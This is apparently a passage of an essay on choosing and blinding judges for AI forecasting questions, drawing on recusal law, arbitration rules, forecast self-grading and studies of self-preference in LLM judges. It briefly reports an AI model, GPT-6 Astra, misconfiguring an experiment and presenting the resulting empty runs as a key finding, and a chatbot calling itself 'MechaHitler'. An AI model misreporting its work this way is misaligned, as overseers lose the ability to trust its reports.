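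Rehnquist's other main argument was that the U.S. Supreme Court has no substitute Justices, so if one steps aside the rest may split evenly and leave the law unsettled. Without him, the vote in *Laird* would have been four to four, and the lower court's ruling for the plaintiffs would have stood. This supports his argument for sitting, but it also supports recusal, because his vote decided the case. An organiser with a pool of judges can usually avoid this dilemma by seating someone else.

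Two of Rehnquist's footnotes are relevant to forecasting panels. In one, he discussed Robert Jackson, who as a Justice voted against a position he had taken as Attorney General. Rehnquist thought this irrelevant to disqualification, because judges must decide whether to sit before they know how they will vote. In the other, he distinguished sharply between opinions given before nomination and those given as a nominee, since a nominee might be announcing a future vote to win the job. An organiser should likewise be wary of a candidate who publishes a confident forecast on the question just after hearing that a seat is open.

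Congress rewrote the disqualification law two years later. It now excludes a federal judge who expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case while working for the government. General views about the law still do not disqualify a judge.

### How experts defend failed predictions

Public commitment matters partly because people are good at explaining away their mistakes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and asked experts about the outcomes after the deadlines had passed (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Those whose predictions had failed were more inclined than the others to accept reasons why the failure didn't count, and many stayed confident in the theory behind the prediction.

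Some experts whose forecasts had failed said they had been almost right. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Some said they were wrong only about the timing and the event would still happen. Others said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened.

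Such defences are sometimes correct. People learn more from a forecast that comes true a month late than from one that never comes true. But experts use these defences unevenly. Those whose forecasts succeed seldom volunteer that they were almost wrong.

A commentator can only use these defences to try to persuade readers, but a judge can write them into a ruling. Vague criteria make this easy. The table gives hypothetical examples for the 2030 question.

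| Defence | A judge who had predicted Yes | A judge who had predicted No |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | AI did nine-tenths of the job, which is close enough | AI only just managed it, and only in easy jobs |
| Just off on timing | A system released in March 2031 shows what was possible in 2030 | The trial ended in January 2031, so the ability came too late |
| Conditions not met | The firms in the trial used the AI badly | The engineers in the comparison were below the median |

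Each of these arguments could be right on the facts, and a judge with no forecast might make it too, so the bias is hard to detect from a single ruling. Even an honest judge may accept arguments a little more readily when they lead to the answer the judge predicted.

### Scott Alexander's bet

The blogger Scott Alexander made such a mistake with only $100 at stake. He writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that in June 2022 he bet a reader that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. They agreed on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The best available model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct "in every particular". If he and the reader disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

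Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed three of the prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. One prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and Alexander counted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". He was "prepared to give it a break" because the robots had not been part of the original bet.

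In the same post, Alexander had been much stricter with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an older model that could not win him the bet, than with the model that could. When DALL-E 2 drew a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside one, he wrote that he would accept this if he were being kind, "but I am being unkind".

Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, asked ten of its raters to check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or was not attached to the tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat had clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

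Surge also showed raters some of the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on the llama's tail. Someone who knows what a picture should contain may see it there, especially if they hope to. A panel could likewise ask outsiders to describe what an AI system has done before telling them the criteria.

Using an outside grader does not guarantee that people will take the result calmly. In January 2024 Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, graded newer images for a prediction contest and found that two of the five prompts had passed. Traders had given a 62% chance that he would grant Alexander the win, and some of them insulted him. In late 2024 Alexander thought that another model had reached three, but he couldn't reach Chen and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT produced images that Alexander graded five out of five,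 and Gwern agreed that he had won.

So Alexander's first ruling was wrong, even though his forecast turned out to be right. The $200 difference between winning and losing can hardly explain the error. He had argued in public that AI would soon overcome this weakness, and an early win would have supported that argument.

The final result also shows the value of tight criteria. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AI has mastered this kind of task, had reason to deny that Alexander had won. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he disputed the larger claim about AI but accepted that Alexander had a strong case on the specifics of the bet.

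### The AI 2027 authors grade themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop into superintelligence. Ten months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track.

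Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 65% depended on how they averaged the results. They averaged first within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the individual predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They preferred the less flattering method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. They explained the choice and published the other figures.

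They graded themselves more leniently on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They reported that progress was "on pace", at 1.04 times the predicted speed, by comparing it with a central run of their 2025 model. The graph they had published at the time contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph predicted. They disclosed this as well. The corrected curve is the right comparison for improving the model, but the forecast should be scored against the curve that readers saw.

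Kokotajlo and Lifland had more room for judgement on predictions without numbers. The scenario described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs. They did not find much of this, but they judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots had abused users. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Kokotajlo and Lifland listed this as a potential counterexample but left open whether it counted, since users had prompted part of the behaviour.

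Others weighed the same record differently. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that by the authors' own figures the speedup had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the authors replied on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, that this grading was "arguably" too harsh. Their starting estimate had been too high because an important study had not yet come out. That is a reasonable explanation, but the prediction was still wrong.

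Using outside judges does not automatically solve the problem. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind. A month matters for predictions made only a few months ahead. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), maintained by someone with no ties to the scenario's authors, found 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track. It uses the authors' own grades as one of its reference points, so its agreement with them is only partly independent.

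Partial credit can let predictions that were almost right raise a forecaster's score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. Grading on several levels is often sensible, but the person who benefits from the score should not decide what counts as a partial hit.

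*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name, has a useful rule for ambiguous passages. The grader uses the meaning that a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, not "the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". Authors are badly placed to apply this rule to their own work because they remember what they meant, which readers had to work out from the text alone.

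Kokotajlo and Lifland's review is still useful because it is candid and they can explain how they built their model and why they chose each comparison. A panel grading their scenario should read the review as evidence and question both authors about it, but neither author should have a vote.

### A ladder of positions for AI judges

The table ranks positions on AI by how much a judge who holds each one would lose if the ruling went against it. Positions lower in the table call for more caution.

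| Position | Example | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|---|
| General view on timelines | An essay arguing that AI will transform programming | Let the judge sit |
| Dated prediction on a related matter | A forecast that labs will need no human programmers by 2029 | Require disclosure, and exclude a judge who has kept defending a clear miss |
| Recorded forecast on this question | E's probability for the 2030 question | Require disclosure, stop scoring the forecast, and exclude a judge who was nearly certain |
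| Bet on this question | C's $10,000 on No | Exclude the judge while the bet is open |
| The judge's own forecast is what the panel is grading | The *AI 2027* authors on *AI 2027* | Exclude the judge, but accept a written self-assessment |

A forecaster who revises a dated prediction gives some evidence of an open mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had previously moved his estimate later. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, which is close to the 2030 question but not the same. Other things being equal, someone whose estimate has moved both ways is a better candidate for judge than someone whose estimate has not changed in five years.

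A judge who has forecast the question itself has a more serious conflict than one who has only made a related prediction, because the ruling directly affects that judge's forecasting record. Barring people from grading their own forecasts follows from the principle behind the IBA's strictest list, that nobody may be their own judge.

### Where C and E stand

C is on the fourth step. The ruling directly decides whether C wins or loses the bet, a difference of $20,000, whereas its effect on a shareholding would depend on how the market reacted. C therefore has a significant financial interest in the outcome. The IBA lets nobody waive that kind of conflict, so C cannot judge while the bet is open.

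The organiser should apply the same rule to a bet of $50. A small bet creates little financial conflict, but a judge can easily avoid making one, and Alexander's first ruling was inaccurate even though he had only $100 at stake. A simple ban also avoids arguments about what counts as small for a particular judge.

C could close the bet before joining the panel, though perhaps at a loss. Suppose that by 2028 the chance of a No has fallen to 20%. C's side of the bet pays $20,000 on a No, including the original $10,000, so it is worth about $4,000. C would lose $6,000 by selling at that price, but would then have no money at stake in the ruling.

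C's reputation as a critic would remain an issue. The bet is weaker evidence on this point than it seems, because anyone who thinks No is slightly more likely than Yes can sensibly bet on No at even odds. C's articles are better evidence. If C has acknowledged AI's successes in them as well as its failures, C could serve on the panel after closing the bet and disclosing it. If C has answered every new result by explaining why it does not count, C is in much the same position as Orrego Vicuña and should stay off the panel.

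E is on the third step, and E's stake depends on the forecast. Suppose the organiser scores forecasters by their squared error, a common method in which lower is better. If E gave Yes a probability of *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² after a Yes and *p*² after a No. The difference is:

*p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1

| E's probability of Yes | Penalty after a Yes | Penalty after a No | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
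| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If E forecast 50%, E's score is the same whether the question resolves Yes or No, but a forecast of 99% gives E nearly the largest possible stake in a Yes. Hiding other people's forecasts from the judges would not help here, since E will remember E's own.

The organiser can remove the effect on E's score by no longer scoring the forecast once E joins the panel. E should have to choose early between judging and being scored, ideally when the question opens. Otherwise a forecaster who was doing badly could join the panel to escape a poor score. The forecast should stay public.

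The ruling would still affect E's reputation, and how much again depends on the probability E gave. Someone who says 70% expects a No in three of every ten such cases, so a No would do their reputation little harm. It would do much more harm to someone who said 99% and built a following on it. A reasonable rule would let E judge the question if all of E's forecasts on it were between 10% and 90% and E has not campaigned for either answer. These limits are arbitrary, and an organiser could defend 5% and 95% just as well, provided forecasters know the limits from the start.

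## What to do when every qualified judge has a tie

Strict rules can leave an organiser with too few judges. Of the five candidates for the 2030 panel, A is out because of the lab job, and C is out while the bet is open. D must decline if the former lab won't allow a fuller disclosure, and B's grant seems to be one of the ties that need everyone's express consent. That leaves E, provided E was never nearly certain of the answer. If the same proportion of 20 experts were lost, four would remain for seven seats.

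Part of the shortage may come from defining expertise too narrowly. The panel has to know what a median software engineer does all day, and someone who has spent 15 years hiring engineers for an insurance company probably knows that better than A does. A statistician who has never worked on AI can spot a badly designed trial. The legal essay *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, a challenge to the maxim that nobody may judge their own cause, discusses lost expertise as one drawback of disqualifying judges. But the panel loses expertise only when nobody without a tie has it, so organisers should look for such people before relaxing the rules.

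### The rule of necessity

In court, the rule of necessity lets a judge with a disqualifying interest hear a case if virtually all the other available judges have the same interest and nobody could otherwise decide it (Bayer 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*). The law firm Wiggin (2019) traces the principle to England in 1430.

The leading modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). In four consecutive years, Congress had stopped or reduced cost-of-living raises for senior officials, including federal judges. A group of judges sued because the Constitution forbids Congress to cut judges' pay while they are in office. Any federal judge who heard the case would be ruling on federal judges' pay. Every justice except Harry Blackmun took part anyway, reasoning that the litigants would otherwise lose "their right to a forum". The judges who sued won for two of the years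 and lost for the other two.

The Court had done the same in *Evans v. Gore* (1920), when it decided that judges did not have to pay income tax on their salaries. When the government later wanted that precedent overturned, the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* pointed out that only the Supreme Court could do it. The justices again sat despite their financial interest, and in 2001 they ruled against it, holding that judges must pay taxes that apply to everyone. The rule of necessity lets judges with a conflict decide a case, but it does nothing to reduce their bias.

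The rule applies only when there is no substitute. Another judge can normally replace a conflicted trial or appeal judge, according to a passage from *United States v. Claiborne* (1986) quoted by the legal research service Alexi. The rule also stops litigants from halting a case by objecting to every judge. In an order published by Leagle, a court cited *Will* when it refused to disqualify all seven of its justices. A forecaster who expected to lose might similarly object to every member of an AI panel.

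When every qualified judge has a tie, an organiser of forecasts should still choose the people with the smallest ones. It will rarely face true necessity, because it can usually recruit more widely or, if that fails, leave the question unresolved. Forecasters would then go without a score, but nobody would be denied a legal right. AI experts' ties also differ in size and in the direction they might bias a judgement, whereas the judges in *Will* had much the same interest, so replacing one with another would have changed nothing. Applying the court maxim quoted by Bayer, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified", to the 2030 panel would let A back in merely because B has a grant. It would also reward a lab for funding nearly every expert in the field.

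### The IBA's allowance for small fields

In maritime, sports and commodities arbitration, parties often choose from a small group of specialists or a compulsory list, and the same people are appointed repeatedly. The IBA normally expects arbitrators to disclose if one of the parties has appointed them at least twice in the past three years. A footnote to its guidelines relaxes this expectation in fields where repeat appointments are customary.

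The 2014 version of the footnote required no disclosure if all the parties should have been familiar with the custom. Under the 2024 version, disclosure "may still be desirable", though its scope and the consequences of repeat appointments may differ from usual. The IBA became less willing to assume that everyone in a small field already knows who works with whom.

The allowance covers repeat appointments and doesn't excuse working for a party or owning shares in one. For AI panels, it supports letting the same few experts judge repeatedly for the same organiser, but it doesn't support seating A on the ground that most people who understand frontier models work at labs.

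### Waivers with published reasons

A waiver lets a judge sit despite a known conflict. In arbitration, the parties grant the waiver. For serious conflicts, the IBA also requires that the other arbitrators and any appointing institution know about the conflict. Thousands of forecasters can't all sign a waiver, so the FDA's practice for its advisory committees is a better model.

Under the conflict-of-interest statute for US officials, the official who appoints a committee member can certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. When the FDA grants such a waiver, it consents to the potential conflict on the public's behalf. It must normally post the type and size of the member's financial interest on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, along with its reasons for the waiver.

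The people who grant waivers usually also have to fill the seats, so they tend to treat almost any expert as indispensable when a meeting is close. Congress tried to control this in 2007 by requiring the FDA to reduce its rate of waivers each year, but dropped the requirement in 2012. A numerical cap can exclude a valuable judge with a small tie merely because the organiser has used up its quota.

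Specific reasons make a waiver easier to check. A waiver for judge B could state that the lab grant is worth $400,000, that a renewal application is pending, and that the organiser approached 12 people with similar knowledge, of whom nine declined and three had larger ties. Forecasters could then dispute the need for B by naming a thirteenth person. If the organiser cited only B's "unique expertise", forecasters would have nothing to check.

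### Experts who give evidence but cannot vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to decide whether substances cause cancer. Some of the people who know most about a chemical are employees of its manufacturer. The agency can include them as "invited specialists", a role described in the preamble to its *Monographs*, but only in limited numbers and when necessary. They contribute their knowledge to the discussions, but they don't draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, and they take no part in the evaluation.

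This arrangement suits A, who may know that a public test understates what the lab's system can do, or that staff fixed the system's errors by hand during a demonstration. The panel can hear this from A without giving A a vote.

The weak point is the discussion, where a persuasive expert without a vote can affect the ruling more than a biased judge who votes but keeps quiet. Suppose each of the seven judges would have an even chance of voting Yes, and A's presence in the room raises each judge's chance to 55%. The chance of a Yes ruling then rises from 50% to 61%. If A instead had one of the seven votes, had an 80% chance of voting Yes and influenced nobody else, the chance of a Yes ruling would be 59%.

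The organiser should therefore be stricter than the cancer agency and treat A only as a witness, who leaves before the judges deliberate. The panel should also put the same questions to someone with the opposite interest, such as C. This takes longer, and some experts will decline to do the work without getting a vote.

### Balancing opposed interests

An organiser could instead give votes to conflicted judges on both sides. Rogers defends a similar practice, in which opposing parties choose arbitrators. To estimate the effect, we can again assume that seven judges vote independently and that a judge without a tie is equally likely to vote Yes or No.

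Now suppose two of the seven have ties that give each an 80% chance of voting Yes. Both vote Yes 64% of the time, and then Yes needs only two of the other five votes, for which the chance is about 81%. They split 32% of the time, which leaves the other five to decide at even odds. Both vote No 4% of the time, and then Yes needs four of the other five votes, a chance of about 19%. The overall chance of a Yes is:

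0.64 × 0.8125 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.69

| Panel | Yes votes needed | Chance of a Yes ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges without ties | 4 | 50% |
| Five without ties, two at 80% | 4 | 69% |
| Five without ties, one at 80% and one at 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Seven judges without ties | 5 | 23% |
| Five without ties, two at 80% | 5 | 38% |

Equal and opposite ties cancel out, but an organiser can't measure exactly how far each judge leans. If the second judge's chance of voting Yes were 40% instead of 20%, Yes would win 56% of the time. A 1% difference in the price of A's shares is worth $20,000, the same as C's bet, so their financial ties look equal. But A also has an employer to please and C has a reputation as a critic, and nobody knows how those compare.

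Balancing judges with opposing ties also reduces accuracy. Suppose the right answer is Yes, and each judge without a tie votes Yes on the evidence 70% of the time. Seven such judges reach the right ruling 87% of the time, and five reach it 84% of the time. Adding two judges who vote Yes 80% and 20% of the time, whatever the evidence, to the panel of five lowers its accuracy to 81%. On this calculation, the organiser would do better to leave both seats empty. Seating the pair helps only if their knowledge improves the other judges' votes, and they could share that knowledge as witnesses.

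Requiring five votes for a Yes doesn't remove the problem either. Two judges who lean towards Yes still raise the chance of a Yes by about 15 percentage points, and a panel without ties would favour No under this rule. The organiser could instead require five votes for either answer and otherwise resolve the question as Ambiguous. With the same two judges, the panel would then rule Yes 38% of the time, No 10% and Ambiguous 52%. About 79% of the Yes or No rulings would be Yes, compared with 69% under a simple majority.

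These figures are for a toss-up, where ties matter most. If the evidence against Yes is so clear that judges without ties vote for it only 10% of the time, Yes has about a 5% chance of winning once the two conflicted judges are added. Like the earlier calculations for this panel, these ignore the effects of shared evidence and persuasion. A judge with a tie could persuade others to lean the same way, though judges who know about the tie may resist that colleague's arguments.

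### Drawing the voters by lot

Parallel Forecast considered drawing lots to decide who would vote on each question. A lottery stops the organiser and the labs from choosing individual judges, and if it takes place late, nobody knows far in advance whom to lobby.

But a fair lottery can still produce a conflicted panel. If six of the 20 people in a pool have ties that favour Yes, a random panel of seven will include about two of them on average. There is a 34% chance that it will include at least three, and about an 8% chance that it will include four or more, a majority.

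The organiser can prevent this by setting a quota before the draw. With 14 people in the pool who have no ties, it can fill all seven seats from them. If there were only five, it could seat all five and draw the other two from those with the smallest ties, perhaps one from each side. It should announce in advance which public random number will settle the draw, such as a national lottery result on a given date, so that it can't redraw until it likes the panel.

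A lottery also doesn't account for how much each person knows about the question. It might put an expert in medical AI on the software panel and leave out the best judge of coding tests. Separate pools for different subjects would help, but each would be smaller, so the shortage would return.

### Proportionate rules for a close community

Moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, face a similar difficulty because they know many of the people whose posts they review. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pays for the moderation and employs some of the moderators, so complaints about CEA can put the moderators in an awkward position. In July 2025 they adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, published by Sarah, the head moderator.

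Moderators tell one another about any conflict, and the larger the conflict, the stronger the reason to have someone else lead the case. A moderator with a minor connection can still offer an opinion. If the connection is major, such as a romantic partner or an employer, the moderator should take great care to avoid even the appearance of pressure. CEA staff should prefer to have an outsider lead cases about CEA, and the team should generally lean against moderating criticism of CEA.

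Under that last instruction, moderators who can't remove a conflict lean against the action that would benefit their employer. A forecasting panel can't copy this directly, because every ruling helps someone and always leaning towards No would itself be a bias. But an organiser could apply the idea to procedure. For example, if a lab funds the organiser, the organiser could exclude the lab's own unpublished test results when in doubt about admitting them.

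The policy is weaker on outside scrutiny. By default, the moderators don't announce when one of them has stepped aside, though they will make exceptions. Sarah discloses being employed by CEA and always being able to influence decisions, for example by vetoing them. The disclosure is admirably frank, but it doesn't remove that power. Informal rules may be enough for deciding whether to delete a comment, but a panel whose ruling settles bets or thousands of scores should publish each recusal and give its staff no veto.

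For the 2030 panel, the organiser could set two levels of strictness when the question opens and use the looser one only if a documented search fails:

| Candidate | If enough judges without ties are available | If the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Written evidence only | Questions at a recorded session, but no deliberation or vote |
| B | Evidence, but no vote | Vote under a published waiver, but no drafting of the reasons |
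| C | Evidence while the bet is open | The same, since C can close the bet |
| D | No seat if the lab blocks disclosure | Evidence on matters the agreement doesn't cover |
| E | Vote, if E's forecasts were moderate | The same |

B is the only candidate who gains a vote under the looser rules. B's tie is moderate and well documented, and B can't end it as easily as C can end a bet.

### AI models as judges

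An organiser short of people might give some seats to AI models, which have no salary, shares or career and can read every page of evidence. But the companies that make these models may care about the ruling, and many models favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference. They may also favour output from other models by the same maker.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The answers from a judge's own family came from a smaller or larger model, so no judge rated its own answers.

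The obvious way to detect favouritism is to see whether a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than other answers. That makes Qwen look very biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
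|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(They rounded the figures separately, so Llama's difference is slightly off.) The family effect remained after they accounted for which answers human graders preferred. Familiarity may partly explain it. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the favouritism. If it did, removing the authors' names would not be enough to stop it, because the style would remain.

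The judges also had a more basic fault in that their verdicts depended on the order of the answers. They usually chose whichever came first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the winner changed 55% of the time, and 79% of the time for the Gemma judge. Random error can't explain rates that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of two different verdicts is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

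Other research has found favouritism in some models but not others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their smaller relatives, but a Qwen judge was harder on its own. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested that handles both images and text. An organiser therefore can't apply one standard correction and would have to test each model.

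Many of the models in these studies are old, but more capable ones may be no fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Self-preference matters for the 2030 question because the panel may have to compare an AI's software with a median engineer's. A model that overrates AI work would lean towards Yes, as A might. Models can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with favouritism. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra,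 ran an experiment with too small a limit on the length of other models' responses. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that made the same error with the panel's evidence might wrongly vote No.

Using models from several labs solves part of the problem. If the question is which lab's model is best, a panel with one judge from each family stops any lab from having most of the votes. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between such a balanced panel and one in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Balance helps less when comparing AI with people, because every model on the panel might favour the AI's work, just as employees of every lab might want a Yes.

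Models from different labs may also make the same mistakes, partly because they learn from similar text. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Under a standard formula for averages, nine equally reliable judges are worth only two independent ones if any two judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.44. A unanimous vote by seven models could therefore make an organiser much too confident.

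An organiser could test models for bias before relying on them as judges. It would collect pairs of programs, one by a person and one by an AI, and have experienced engineers grade them without knowing which was which. Each model would then judge every pair in both orders. If the models chose the AI's program more often than the engineers did, and a second check confirmed the engineers' grades, the difference would measure the bias that matters for the organiser's question, a preference for AI-written programs. The organiser could repeat the test with all the programs in one format, since *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats style as a possible factor in self-preference.

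Until models pass a test like that, they are more useful as assistants than as voters. A model could search thousands of pages for evidence the judges missed, or write the best case for each answer, with a human checking its quotations. It shouldn't decide alone what the judges read, because a biased choice of evidence could influence all seven votes.

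## Hiding who made the forecasts

A judge with no job, shares or bet at stake may still grade a forecast generously out of admiration for its author, or harshly out of dislike. One remedy is to hide the author's name. Many scientific journals and conferences do this when they send papers to reviewers, and their experiments show how much names affect reviews and how often reviewers correctly guess who wrote a paper.

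### When a name can matter

When a question is about an official figure, such as the number of jobless claims, the judge has to give the same answer whether or not they know who made the forecasts. The panel has more discretion in its Yes-or-No ruling on the 2030 question, but it can rule without seeing any forecasts, so the organiser can leave them out of the evidence.

Names matter more when judges assess the forecasts themselves. Suppose the organiser also offers a prize for the best-reasoned forecast, and ten forecasters submit short essays in 2027. One forecaster predicts that AI will handle "most routine programming" by the end of 2030. A judge who respects the forecaster may read "routine" as a careful qualification, while a judge who doesn't may read it as a way to avoid being proved wrong. If AI reaches that level in March 2031, the same two judges may disagree about whether the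 forecast was nearly right or wrong.

### Experiments in which names changed the verdict

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of author prominence on peer review. They used a finance paper by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

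| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of the figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. That is harder to defend than treating a laureate's name as evidence that a paper is sound. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person does. The experiment used only one paper, and a less famous name would probably have made less difference.

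Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. They used the scores from the reviewers who couldn't see names as a measure of each paper's quality.

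When reviewers could see names, their odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, compared with other papers of equal measured quality. If an ordinary paper had a 25% chance of a favourable review, an equally good one would have about a 35% chance with a famous author and 41% with an author from one of those companies. Judges who are shown which forecasts came from leading AI labs may favour those forecasts in a similar way.

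These multipliers may overstate the bias. When two reviewers who couldn't see names scored the same paper, their scores had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores measured quality poorly. If famous authors do write better papers, some of the difference in quality would look like favouritism. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names favoured papers from top institutions. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

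### Trials that found little effect

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined randomised trials from biomedical journals. It found no clear effect of hiding names on review quality or the rejection rate, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

The average rejection rate is also a poor measure of favouritism. In the experiment with the Nobel laureate, the two named versions had an average rejection rate of 44%, compared with 48% for the version without a name. Comparing only these figures would show a four-point difference and miss the gap of more than 40 points between the versions naming Smith and Inoua.

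Other studies looked for bias towards particular groups. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, a study of abstracts, found what its title describes. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers assess 1,200 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health with and without identifying details. White applicants scored slightly better than matched Black applicants when reviewers saw the unredacted versions. Redaction halved the gap by worsening the White applicants' scores, though the main planned test was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

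*Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) describes a similar but clearer pattern at the journal *Functional Ecology*. Over three years, the journal randomly assigned roughly 3,700 submissions to have names shown or hidden. Authors from wealthy countries did better when reviewers saw their names, while authors from poorer countries did about equally well either way. At both the journal and the health agency, hiding names removed one group's advantage without raising anyone else's scores. Removing that advantage would still help lesser-known entrants in a contest with one prize.

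### How to redact a forecast

The secretariat should redact essays when forecasters submit them, rather than years later when the result is known. The forecasters can then check that the redacted version keeps their meaning, and nobody can adjust the wording to fit the outcome.

Blinding should first remove names, employers, links and references to the author's earlier work. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who had written the papers. At the two conferences that asked about citations, reviewers said citations had revealed the authors in 37% and 44% of the reviews with guesses.

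Next, the secretariat should rewrite distinctive prose in a plain style, keeping every probability, date and reason. For example:

| Original | Version for the judges |
|---|---|
| I said it when I left the lab and I said it after my compiler bet: the doubters will be eating their hats by Christmas 2029. Models went from toy compilers to real ones in a year. Call it 85%. | Models went from writing toy compilers to writing real ones in a year. The forecaster puts the chance that AI will reach this level by Christmas 2029 at 85%. |

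If the panel has only one prominent forecast to grade, the secretariat should mix in others from about the same date, on the same subject and in the same format, including some that turned out to be wrong. The judges then grade the whole set without being told which forecast prompted the exercise.

Nakamura and colleagues report that staff spent two to eight hours redacting each grant application, plus two to four hours checking it. At that rate, redacting and checking ten long forecasts would take 40 to 120 hours, though short essays should take much less.

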